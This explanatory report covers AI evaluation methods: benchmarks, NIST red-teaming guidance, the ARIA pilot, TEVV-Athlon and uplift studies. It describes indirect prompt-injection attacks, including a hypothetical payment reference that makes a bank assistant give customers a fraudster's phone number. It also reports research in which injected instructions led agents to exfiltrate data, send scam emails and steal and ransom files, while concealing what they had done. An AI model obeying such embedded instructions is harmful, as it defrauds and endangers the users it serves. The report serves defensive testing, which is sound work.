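Benchmarks remain the easiest way to get comparable scores for different models. The bank could run its 1,000 questions on ten candidate models in an afternoon, whereas a two-month red-team exercise on each would not be feasible. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money, and the Network recommends them as a baseline or a screening tool, with people reviewing the results periodically. Epoch's tasks may be a better guide to real work, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they take more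 effort to run than most standard benchmarks.

A benchmark is also easy to repeat. When the developer replaced the model behind the bank's assistant, the bank could have rerun the test on the new version overnight to see whether anything had got worse. Red teamers can't easily repeat an exercise exactly, because they learn from each attempt.

Contamination is the weakness that a government agency is best placed to fix, because it can keep test data secret and has no model to sell. In July 2026 NIST started a programme called AI Technology Evaluation to do this. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), NIST will act as a neutral host between data providers and model providers. Data providers supply an original dataset that nobody else can access, with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs on the hidden data and scores in the same way. NIST then publishes the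 results on a leaderboard with their uncertainties. A hospital, for example, could find out how leading models perform on its own scans without releasing the scans to the developers.

The programme is voluntary and still very small. It began with one model's results on three image-analysis tests, which NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists as quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but will add only a very limited number in the first of four phases and has set no dates for the rest.

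Hidden test data solves only part of the problem, because a secret question can still measure the wrong thing or be unlike anything a user would ask. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* caution against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. The agency thinks some generalisation "might be possible in some circumstances" with many more datasets.

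## What should red teaming include, and when should it be repeated?

Red teamers decide what to try next after seeing how the system responded to their last attempt, so they can find weaknesses that nobody thought to include in a benchmark, where the questions are written in advance. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term to the military and cybersecurity, where it meant efforts to uncover problems in a plan, an organisation or a technical system.

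### The guidance and its status

Most of NIST's finalized guidance on red teaming is in AI 600-1, the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). NIST calls each item a "suggested action" and notes that not every action applies to every organisation, so the items are not requirements.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, gives the most detailed instructions. It advises model developers on preventing serious misuse, such as building a biological weapon or attacking computer networks, but much of its advice on running a red-teaming exercise would also suit the bank.

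The current version of AI 800-1 is the second draft, which NIST says followed comments from more than 70 experts on the first. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page gave 15 March 2025 as the deadline for comments. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology rules still listed the status as "processing consultation" in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. NIST has announced no final version since.

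An international standard on red teaming is at an even earlier stage. ISO and IEC registered the project, numbered 42119-7, in April 2025. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is due to cover definitions, risks, routes of attack, and how to plan and carry out an exercise on any kind of AI system. In August 2026, the *Artificial intelligence* page of DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as an approved work item, so nobody can comply with it yet. But ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, a companion document on systems that generate text, is already building on it.

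Testers who want a complete procedure now can use the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published in October 2026 by OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. The procedure has eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and repair. Japan also has a red-teaming guide, and the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful models to carry out adversarial testing.

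### Deciding what to attack

The AI 800-1 draft recommends starting with threat profiles. A threat profile sets out who might misuse the system, what they would try to do, how the system would help them, and how harm would follow. One of the bank's profiles might describe a fraud gang with a few accounts at the bank and no inside help. The gang wants the assistant to give customers a false phone number so that they call it and reveal their passwords.

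The same weakness may need several profiles, because a criminal group and a foreign government would use it differently. The institute also asks developers to consider only the extra risk that the model creates. If the gang could do just as well by sending text messages, the assistant adds little risk. Here it adds a lot, because the false number appears in the bank's own app as the bank's advice.

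Next, the organisation decides which version of the system to test. The draft suggests considering the model with and without its safeguards, as well as the finished product. For the bank, the finished product matters most, because the model could not read the payment reference until engineers connected it to customer accounts.

The subjects AI 600-1 suggests for red teaming also include prompt injection, help with writing malicious code or convincing scam messages, and leaks of confidential information or training data. To look for discrimination, testers can change one detail about a person in a prompt and compare the answers. NIST suggests working out where red teaming would be most useful, so the bank doesn't have to cover everything.

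A team that relies only on its own threat profiles may overlook whole kinds of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a NIST draft, offers a common list. It classifies attacks by the kind of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, someone who corrupts training data acts before the system is finished and needs access to that data, whereas someone who sends the penny payment acts while the system is in use and needs only a bank account. NIST released the draft, SP 2400-102, on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December.

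SP 2400-102 succeeds the AI 100-2 series, whose previous edition came from NIST (2025). The abstracts of the two editions are almost the same, apart from "SI" in place of "AI". The main change is in coverage; NIST (2026) wrote in a bulletin that the new edition focuses on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately.

The indexes let different teams refer to the same attack in the same way. The bank could ask its red team which entries it had tried, which it had skipped, and why. NIST intends the taxonomy as a common language for later standards and practice guides, so testers still have to decide which attacks matter to a bank and how many times to try them.

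### Choosing the testers

In AI 600-1, NIST describes four kinds of red team. The first is made up of members of the public, who bring their own experience and who NIST thinks can be more effective in large groups. The second is made up of specialists in the subject or the type of attack, so the bank might hire former fraud investigators. The third is a mixed team, which can help where specialists are scarce because members of the public can write prompts for experts to check or rework. The fourth pairs people with an AI system that generates attacks. This can cost less than using people alone, and NIST notes that people and AI may be good at drawing out different harms.

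NIST also suggests checking that the testers do not work on developing the same model. The AI 800-1 draft adds that testers should have no incentives that conflict with their goal, which would exclude anyone whose bonus depends on an on-time release. *AI Red Teaming*, which Spring and Bawa wrote for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), goes further and defines AI red teaming as evaluation by a third party. By that definition, the bank's own security staff could not red-team its assistant.

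### Time, information and access

Real attackers often have advantages that testers lack. For example, a fraud gang may have months to attack a bank's system, while the bank's red team has two weeks to test it. The AI 800-1 draft advises organisations to compare attackers' resources with testers' and make up for the difference, for instance by giving testers more access to the model or dividing a hard task into easier parts. Testers should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If the organisation withholds details of its safeguards, it should say so.

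Testers may also need legal protection, because the terms of service for most AI products forbid much of what a red team does. The draft suggests waiving those terms and the testers' legal liability.

Access can range from an ordinary account to the model's code and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The draft asks for the lowest level of access at which the red team can reach its goal. If testers can defeat the safeguards only with the weights, a developer that keeps its weights secret is in a much better position than one whose safeguards fail for anyone with an account.

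### Deciding what counts as a failure

To find out whether the system is dangerous, the organisation has to define success before testing starts, because red teamers can usually get a language model to produce something embarrassing. The AI 800-1 draft calls for a clearly defined task and a way to measure whether the team completed it. Some tasks are too dangerous or unethical to carry out, so testers use a substitute. The substitute should be at least as easy as the real task, since otherwise a team could fail at it while a criminal succeeded at the real one. The bank could use dummy accounts and count an attempt as successful if the assistant gives out any phone number that does not belong to the bank.

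*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of a large public competition. In an indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack used in the penny payment, the harmful instruction is in data that the agent reads. An attack usually had to pass two automated judges. One checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. The other scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply concealed what had happened, and each score had to be above 7.

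In most scenarios, an attack that caused harm but left a visible sign of it did not count as successful. That makes sense for studying hidden attacks, but the results leave out some harmful actions. The organisers based the threshold of 7 on earlier competitions and did not tune it to the new data. A different threshold would probably have produced different success rates.

Refusing too much can also be a failure. When NIST's institute co-judged a 2025 challenge, Gray Swan (2025), which runs such competitions, listed "over-refusals" among the things the judges would assess. A bank assistant that refused to discuss any payment would resist the penny attack but be useless to customers.

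### Reporting, repair and retesting

For each exercise, the AI 800-1 draft recommends recording the risks tested, the goal, the team's members and expertise, and the time, resources and access they had. It also recommends summarising how far the team succeeded and what its members think the result means. AI 600-1 adds the instructions given to testers. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the team found no serious failures because the system was strong or because the exercise was short.

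NIST advises analysing the results further before using them to make decisions. It also suggests sharing them with the people who have the authority to approve a release, and setting minimum standards for approval. If the bank sets these standards before testing, managers will find it harder to lower them when a launch date is near. After the exercise, the organisation can measure how many of the recommendations its staff carry out.

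If developers add safeguards because of a red team's findings, the AI 800-1 draft recommends considering another red-teaming exercise with those safeguards in place. The bank skipped this step when it fixed the payment-reference weakness. A good retest would repeat the original message and try new ones, because engineers may have blocked only the wording that the testers reported. If the risk is still too high, the draft's options include delaying or limiting the release. For example, the bank could launch an assistant that answers general questions but has no access to payments.

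### The agent-hijacking evaluation of January 2025

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes an early NIST experiment that showed how much a security score depends on the attacks used in the test. CAISI published it when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. The paper uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

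The researchers used AgentDojo, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the data the agent reads contains an instruction to do something harmful. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

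The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the US and British institutes then developed new attacks tailored to this model, using a random sample of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. Their strongest attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so real attackers might not need detailed knowledge of their target system.

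The model is long out of date, so the 81% figure doesn't show how often current models fail. The experiment is still a good reason not to rely on a list of known attacks. The new version of Claude was much safer than the previous one against the listed attacks, but the red teamers found others that worked.

The researchers also added three kinds of harm that the benchmark had left out: running a program from an untrusted source, sending large amounts of the user's data to a stranger, and emailing personalised scam messages to the user's contacts. They often succeeded with all three.

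Across five harmful tasks, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but some tasks succeeded much more often than others and some did far more damage. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal and delete the user's files and then demand a ransom. CAISI concluded that evaluators should report results for each task separately, since even a low success rate can matter if the damage would be severe.

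### One attempt or twenty-five

CAISI also tried each attack on those five tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Repeated attempts help an attacker in the same way that they help a model scored by pass@k, where one success in several attempts is enough.

If an attack has a fixed chance p of success each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

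1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With 25 attempts, the chance is about 93%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 93% | over 99.9% |

Each attempt costs the gang a penny. If the attack works 10% of the time, sending it to 25 customers gives the gang a 93% chance of deceiving the assistant at least once. The bank can make the attack less likely to work and can also limit the number of attempts, for example by blocking an account that sends the same odd message to several strangers.

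The formula can mislead if the starting figure is an average. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, yet CAISI measured 80%. Some attacks probably worked easily, while others hardly ever worked, however often the researchers repeated them. For example, if 80% of the attacks worked 71% of the time and the rest never did, the average success rate would be 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. Testers should therefore repeat each attack separately before calculating the odds.

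### Results from a public competition

NIST's centre later helped analyse the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. In it, 464 people attacked 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

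Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so a buyer can't infer a model's security from its benchmark scores. Some kinds of attack worked across many scenarios and several model families. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A tester with little time might therefore start with attacks that have worked on the most robust models.

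The organisers describe the success rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. Participants had advantages that most criminals lack, since they could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but they couldn't adapt an attack over several turns. The rates therefore don't measure how often real attacks work.

### Red teaming as ordinary software testing

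Spring and Bawa argue that AI red teaming should be part of an organisation's normal software testing, because software engineers have long dealt with repeated attacks and unpredictable faults. AI systems are software, so in their view TEVV for AI belongs within TEVV for software, which goes back more than four decades.

Spring and Bawa argue that three common reasons for treating AI separately also apply to other software: safety risks, the need for special reliability tests, and unpredictability. Software faults in a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 led to several deaths in the 1980s. The software in a car's automatic brakes has to cope with slippery roads and unexpected pedestrians. A 2021 flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, meant that a tiny change in the data it received could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

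If the bank followed this advice, the payment-reference weakness would go into the same tracking system as a faulty login page. Someone would be responsible for fixing it, and a test for it would run before every release. The bank would also save the cost of a second testing process. ISO/IEC similarly plans to align its red-teaming methods with ISO/IEC 29119, an existing set of software-testing standards. DIN lists a joint group of the AI and software-engineering committees as responsible for the project.

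The comparison with ordinary software is weaker for repairs. A programmer can often remove a conventional flaw by changing a few lines of code. CAISI describes hijacking as a new form of an old problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, but current agents generally have to combine the two in a single input. Engineers can block one version of the penny message without being sure they have stopped the next. Spring and Bawa say AI needs some new tools and techniques but not a drastically different approach. That seems right for managing the work, as long as nobody assumes that passing a test means a fix has removed the weakness.

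### When to repeat the exercise

AI 600-1 suggests evaluating both risky capabilities and safeguards before deployment and "on an ongoing basis". It also calls for organisations to plan regular adversarial testing, but leaves the interval to them. Some changes are reasons to test again sooner.

| What has happened | What the guidance suggests | Document |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation has fine-tuned or enhanced another company's model | Re-evaluate the model and check that its safety and security controls still work | AI 600-1 |
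| The system has moved into a new field or unfamiliar conditions | Reassess the risks, and review why the system seemed safe in the first place | AI 600-1 |
| Developers have added safeguards after finding a risk | Consider red-teaming again with the safeguards in place | AI 800-1 draft |
| An incident has occurred | Review the response, look for gaps and update procedures | AI 600-1 |
| People have misused the model in a new way | Strengthen the safeguards or add new ones | AI 800-1 draft |

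After an incident or a new kind of misuse, the organisation will often change its safeguards, which is itself a reason for another exercise.

The bank also has to allow for changes its supplier makes. The developer replaced the model two weeks after the benchmark run. Although the bank had not fine-tuned the model itself, it could no longer be sure that earlier red-team results applied. Attacks that used to fail might now work, and the fix for the payment-reference weakness might have stopped working.

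New tools can make an existing weakness more dangerous. For now, the message in the penny payment can only make the assistant give bad advice. If the bank lets the assistant make transfers, the same message might make it move money. The bank should test the assistant again before turning on that feature, even if the model and its safeguards have not changed.

Repeating the full exercise after every small update would be too expensive, so the bank could save every successful attack and rerun them all automatically whenever something changes. It could bring back human testers at fixed intervals, and also after an incident or when there is a new model, tool or use. Human testers would still be needed because the automatic tests would show whether old weaknesses had returned but probably wouldn't find new ones.

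Some red teaming is possible only after release. The AI 800-1 draft recommends testing whether the misuse monitoring system detects the red team's attacks. It also recommends paying outsiders who report flaws, promising not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and considering whether to give vetted researchers a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

### What a clean result is worth

Critics of red teaming can fairly say that finding no failure proves little. Suppose the bank's testers make 200 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. (This limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts.) At that rate, a gang that tried 50 times would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

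Even that calculation assumes that the gang's attacks would resemble the testers'. In the hijacking evaluation, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest known one. Dziemian and colleagues point out that newer attacks have easily beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. In their own competition, participants kept finding successful attacks at a fairly steady rate until the end, with no sign of running out of ideas.

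In its AI 800-1 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that real attackers are hard to imitate and that safeguards are often brittle. It suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk estimated before release and the risk expected in real use, because attackers will keep learning afterward. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is severe or the estimate is uncertain.

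A failed attack is stronger evidence that the safeguards work if the testers had every advantage. If former fraud investigators had a month, full details of the safeguards and a reward for success, and still failed, the bank has fairly good evidence that an ordinary gang would struggle too, but much weaker evidence about a hostile government. A successful attack is more conclusive, and the bank can start fixing the weakness the same day.

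### Comparing one exercise with another

Red-team results are hard to compare because teams differ in skill, time, access and rules. Even within one exercise, the success rate depends on how the organisers count. In the competition, participants could try an attack as often as they liked and choose which attempts to submit for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions, so a company could accurately report whichever rate suited it.

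A shared competition removes some of these problems, because everyone attacks the same models in the same scenarios under the same rules. The organisers hid the models' names so participants couldn't target a company they disliked. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers. But a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes, and the models' settings differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the worst result, was one of three models that ran with "thinking" mode on.

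Comparisons over time are harder still. Developers can prepare for attacks that testers reuse every year, but when testers use new attacks, a change in the score may come from the attacks rather than the model. Testers can report old and new attacks separately, as CAISI did with its 11% and 81% results. Dziemian and colleagues plan further competitions and aim to update their results every quarter.

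### Failures that nobody looks for

Red teamers tend to find the kinds of failure they look for. The original AgentDojo benchmark did not include mass data theft, so nobody using it would have learned that agents were vulnerable to that attack. The bank's red team, whose members pose as fraudsters, might never check whether the assistant gives worse mortgage advice to customers with foreign names.

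NIST's AI 600-1 mainly recommends varied teams, with a mix of disciplines and demographic backgrounds and knowledge of both the field and the society where people will use the system. To find unforeseen failures, it also suggests role-playing exercises and chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see what happens. After release, public reports and rewards for outside researchers extend the search for failures.

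None of these methods would reliably have revealed that some customers mistook a mortgage estimate for a binding quote. A field test found that problem, and NIST's ARIA pilot used field testing alongside red teaming.

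## How are benchmarks, red teaming and tests with real users combined?

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme tests the same applications with scripted questions, a red team and ordinary users. Earlier NIST evaluations concentrated on accuracy, bias or separate technical abilities, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Mark Przybocki, who heads NIST's Information Access Division, told the site that AI systems were too complex to sum up in a single number. NIST published the results of the ARIA pilot in November 2025 as AI 700-2.

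### Three kinds of test in the ARIA pilot

NIST reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, all of them chatbots. Each attempted one or more of three tasks. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to tell people about a television series without giving away parts of the plot they had not seen. In Meal Planner, it suggested food that suited a person's diet, and in Pathfinder, it helped people plan a trip.

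These trivial-looking tasks stand in for more serious ones. A plot twist, according to the instructions NIST (2025) gave its red team, represents private, proprietary or dangerous information that a system should withhold. A recipe that ignores someone's allergy represents failures of personalisation, including harmful bias, and an invented landmark represents confidently stated falsehoods. The testers could look for these failures without handling real secrets.

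Each task had guardrails setting out what an application must withhold and what it must provide. Revealing an ending broke a guardrail, but so did withholding harmless facts, such as the actors' other programmes. An application therefore could not pass by refusing to answer.

Model testing, the part closest to a benchmark, used a fixed script of three prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel. The meal script begins with a request for how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and later prompts add a vegetarian, a $50 budget, nut allergies and someone with coeliac disease, who can't eat gluten. One prompt is a request for the meat "the more raw, the better", which a careful application should resist.

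Red teamers worked on the same three tasks and were told to break the guardrails. For example, NIST suggested getting the travel planner to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

Field testers worked without a script. Before each of the three tasks, they had a free session with an application on any subject they liked. For the task, they chose a need of their own, such as catching up on a series, and talked to the chatbot until they felt they had the information they wanted. This shows researchers how people word their requests, what they forget to mention and when they stop asking. The pilot's field test was still somewhat artificial, because testers were instructed to "suppose" they wanted to travel. Someone about to pay for a flight would probably check the answers more carefully.

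### How people scored the conversations

Seven annotators read 508 dialogues, each recording one session between a tester and an application, and made 1,582 annotations. Of these, 964 were about risk and 391 were about how useful the answers were. The rest covered the quality of the content, how the conversation went, and whether the chatbot seemed confident, persuasive or evasive.

Annotators often found it difficult to decide whether an application had broken a guardrail. Of their 741 answers, 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 111 (15%) were "could not tell". In another 223 cases, they didn't answer this question because of their reply to an earlier one. NIST also reports a smaller, "calibrated" set of 267 answers with no undecided cases, of which 49 (18%) were "yes". These figures count annotators' answers, and two annotators often read the same dialogue, so they don't give the share of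 conversations that went wrong.

The testers also filled in questionnaires. Red teamers reported how many attacks they tried, how many worked and how much effort the attacks took. They also noted harmful results outside the scenario, a sensible way to catch failures the organisers did not plan for. Field testers rated the information on seven-point scales, such as inaccurate to accurate, and said whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

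Annotators can check facts that testers may miss, but they can only guess whether the testers were satisfied. For example, a traveller knows whether a travel plan is what she wanted, but she may not know that it includes a ferry that does not exist. An annotator could find that error by looking up the ferry.

### How measurement trees merge the scores

NIST combined all these answers in what it calls a measurement tree. The answers to single questions are at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below it. The result is a score from 0 to 10 on the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Despite the name, a higher score means more risk.

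NIST published the trees for three of the pairings of an application and a task. Their scores fit the following arithmetic:

1. Average the annotators' scores over all the questions they answered about one kind of test.
2. Take the median, or middle value, of the question scores from the testers' questionnaires.
3. For red teaming and field testing, average the annotators' score and the testers' score. Model testing has no human testers, so it keeps the annotators' score.
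4. Take the highest of the three results as the overall score.

In the field test of the TV application, for example, the annotators' score was 3.58 and the testers' was 5.00, which average 4.29. This average was higher than the application's scores in model testing (2.29) and red teaming (3.55), so it became the overall score.

| Score (higher means more risk) | Application A, travel | Application B, TV | Application C, meals |
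|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming, combined | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each one is a different application doing a different task. The useful comparisons are within a column.

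Taking the highest score is cautious, because a good result in one test can't cancel a bad result in another. A plain average would have given the meal planner 4.16 instead of 6.30. But the overall score may depend entirely on the smallest or least reliable test, and the meal planner's 6.30 comes from a script of eight prompts.

### What each test found

The pilot's best evidence for combining different kinds of test is that each of the three applications got its highest risk score from a different kind.

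The travel planner scored 0.72 in model testing, suggesting almost no risk, but 2.88 in red teaming. A buyer who had run only the scripted model tests would have missed most of what the red team found.

The meal planner did much worse on the script than with people, even people who were trying to break it. This may be because the script combined many awkward requirements, while someone planning dinner may mention only one or two. If so, the script was a better test of rare but dangerous combinations, such as a guest with a severe allergy at a large party.

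The field test revealed the most about the TV application. Users strongly disagreed that it had given away spoilers, a perfect score of 0, but they rated it 5.00, the midpoint, for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. A red team that counted only spoilers would have considered the application a success, even though it seems to have told people little that they wanted to know.

In the field tests of the travel and meal planners, users gave lower risk scores than annotators who read the same kind of conversation. Companies often measure quality by customer satisfaction, and these results are a reason to have someone check the content as well.

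### What so small a pilot cannot show

The scores have no margins of error, so some of the differences between tests may be due to chance. NIST plans to measure the uncertainty and carry it through the tree, and to try weighting some answers more than others.

After the testing was over, NIST also decided which questions would count towards the score. Researchers who choose their measures at that point can favour the ones that give interesting results, even unintentionally. In future rounds, NIST intends to match questions to what it is measuring while it designs the evaluation.

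The pilot covered seven applications from five volunteers, which can't represent the market. Its tasks were also stand-ins for real risks, and a chatbot that refuses to reveal how *Friends* ends may still reveal a patient's address. Researchers asked people whether they expected to cook the meal, so the pilot measured intentions rather than what happened afterwards. It shows that researchers can run the three tests together and merge the results, but not that a high CoRIx score predicts harm.

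On 18 September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the parts of an ARIA-style evaluation for anyone who wants to run one. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, similarly plans field testing and red teaming together for systems in the settings where organisations use them.

### Building tests from objectives with TEVV-Athlon

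Organisations have to design tests around their own purposes. The TEVV-Athlon framework, which NIST published as a draft (AI 200-2) in August 2026, is a method for doing that. It covers everything from simple statistical models to AI agents. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, points out that the draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass.

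The framework has four stages:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The organisation states what it wants to learn about the system and arranges the evaluation around those objectives.
2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and how.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests and collects the data.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** It interprets the results together and asks what they can support.

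NIST calls the finished set of tests a TEVV-Athlon. It consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. In ARIA's terms, a red-teaming session would be something like an Event, a questionnaire would be a Tool, and the answers about accuracy would supply data for a Block.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes, to save doctors time and keep errors out of patients' records. A vendor's score for transcription accuracy is weak evidence that the assistant will do either, because an almost perfect transcript can still contain the wrong dose.

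In the second stage, the hospital defines a serious error as a wrong drug, dose, allergy or diagnosis, or the omission of one. It then sets up three tests. The first is a benchmark of 300 recorded mock consultations, each with a note that two doctors have agreed on. The second is a red team exercise in which actors play patients who correct themselves, contradict a relative or tell the assistant to record a prescription that the doctor never made. The third is a field test in which 20 doctors use the assistant with volunteers. The hospital logs the doctors' edits, times their work and plants a few errors in the drafts to see whether they notice.

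The fourth stage combines the separate results from the third. For example, if the assistant gets 97% of facts right in the benchmark and a typical note contains 40 facts, an average draft has 1.2 errors (40 × 0.03). If doctors in the field test catch only half of the planted errors, about 0.6 errors per note will end up in patients' records. The hospital needs both tests to estimate this figure. The estimate is accurate only if its assumptions hold, including that doctors catch real errors as often as planted ones.

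The hospital might respond by highlighting every drug and dose in the draft for the doctor to confirm, and then repeating the field test. It also has to check what the test left out. If all 300 consultations were in English, the test provides no evidence about appointments with an interpreter.

The draft warns about Goodhart's law: a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it their target. If the hospital paid the vendor according to the benchmark score, the vendor would have a reason to improve the score and little reason to help tired doctors notice errors. Marks reports that NIST recommends several complementary methods, including real-world testing, but worries that compliance departments will turn the framework into a checklist.

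Another drawback of TEVV-Athlon's flexibility is that two hospitals that follow it may measure different things, so their results won't be comparable. An organisation that wants an easy pass could also choose easy objectives. The framework can help an honest evaluator ask better questions, but a patient or regulator still has to check what the hospital chose to measure.

### The zero draft for an international standard

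NIST had already outlined a more general document, a zero draft on TEVV, in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). A zero draft is a preliminary text that NIST prepares with public input and then hands to the private-sector-led process that writes voluntary standards. NIST took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025 and planned to write the full text afterwards. The outline appears to be the latest public version.

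Once NIST has written the draft, it will go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and the subcommittee accepts it, its members will develop the standard in the usual way, and NIST will have no more say than a typical contributor. A finished standard could therefore look quite different from the outline.

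Like TEVV-Athlon, the outline starts from an organisation's objectives and leaves the choice of methods open. NIST considers the field too unsettled for detailed technical rules. The two differ mostly in purpose. TEVV-Athlon is a procedure the hospital could try now, while the zero draft would give hospitals, vendors and auditors in many countries a shared set of concepts.

NIST's definitions are stricter than everyday use. Evaluation is the general term, and verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Testing is one method of evaluation, with a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Under these definitions, the hospital's benchmark is a test, but its interviews with doctors are not. NIST also wants the zero draft to avoid the inconsistent uses of "red teaming".

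In the outline, NIST acknowledges limits to TEVV. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, is generally infeasible for large models, and many findings will be probabilities. Knowledge is also divided along the supply chain. A developer may not know how a hospital will use its model, and the hospital lacks the developer's technical insight. For questions about people, NIST suggests using methods from psychology, anthropology and other social sciences, but warns that some, such as interviews, can be subjective if researchers are careless.

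### Human uplift studies

Even if the doctors in the hospital's field test like the assistant and finish their notes quickly, they might have done just as well without it. The Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* describes a playbook that separates three questions: whether a tool works as intended, whether people use it, and whether it improves outcomes. To answer the third, the hospital needs to compare outcomes with and without the assistant.

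A human uplift study provides one. Researchers assign people at random to do a task with an AI system or without it, and compare the results:

effect of the AI = average result with AI − average result without AI

The people without AI are the control group. Doctors who volunteer to try new software may be younger, faster or less busy than their colleagues. Assigning the assistant at random tends to even out those differences, so researchers can more confidently attribute any remaining difference in results between the groups to the assistant.

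The effect of using a model can be very different from the model's own score. The hospital's assistant might produce drafts without serious errors 80% of the time, but doctors can change a correct sentence into a wrong one, miss a mistake or spend so long checking that they save no time. Some would have written a perfect note without it. Similarly, a model that answers nearly every question about growing bacteria may not help an amateur with a dangerous project who doesn't know what to ask or can't carry out the instructions. A weaker model might help a great deal if it supplies the one step that person was missing.

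The name "uplift study" is slightly misleading, because AI sometimes gives no uplift. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Becker and colleagues in which access to AI did not improve people's performance. The paper also explains that red teaming can't replace uplift studies because, although it involves people interacting with a model, it often lacks the controlled structure needed to estimate the model's effect.

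On 24 November 2026, NIST announced SP 2400-801, a draft of best practices for uplift studies. The draft is still open for comment, so its advice will probably change. NIST had already listed the lack of human baselines as one of its open measurement questions.

Researchers can also use the framework in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which draws on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. It covers construct and external validity, which also matter for benchmarks. It also covers whether the AI caused the effect and whether the statistics support the conclusion, and includes a principle on transparency and repeatability.

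### What threatens uplift studies

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and, in July and August 2025, interviewed 16 who had experience running such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies. Nine were public, four were under review, and three would probably never be published because of security or commercial concerns. Six dealt with biology, and seven looked at least partly at whether AI could help an attacker. Fifteen of the 16 studies randomly assigned people to at least two groups.

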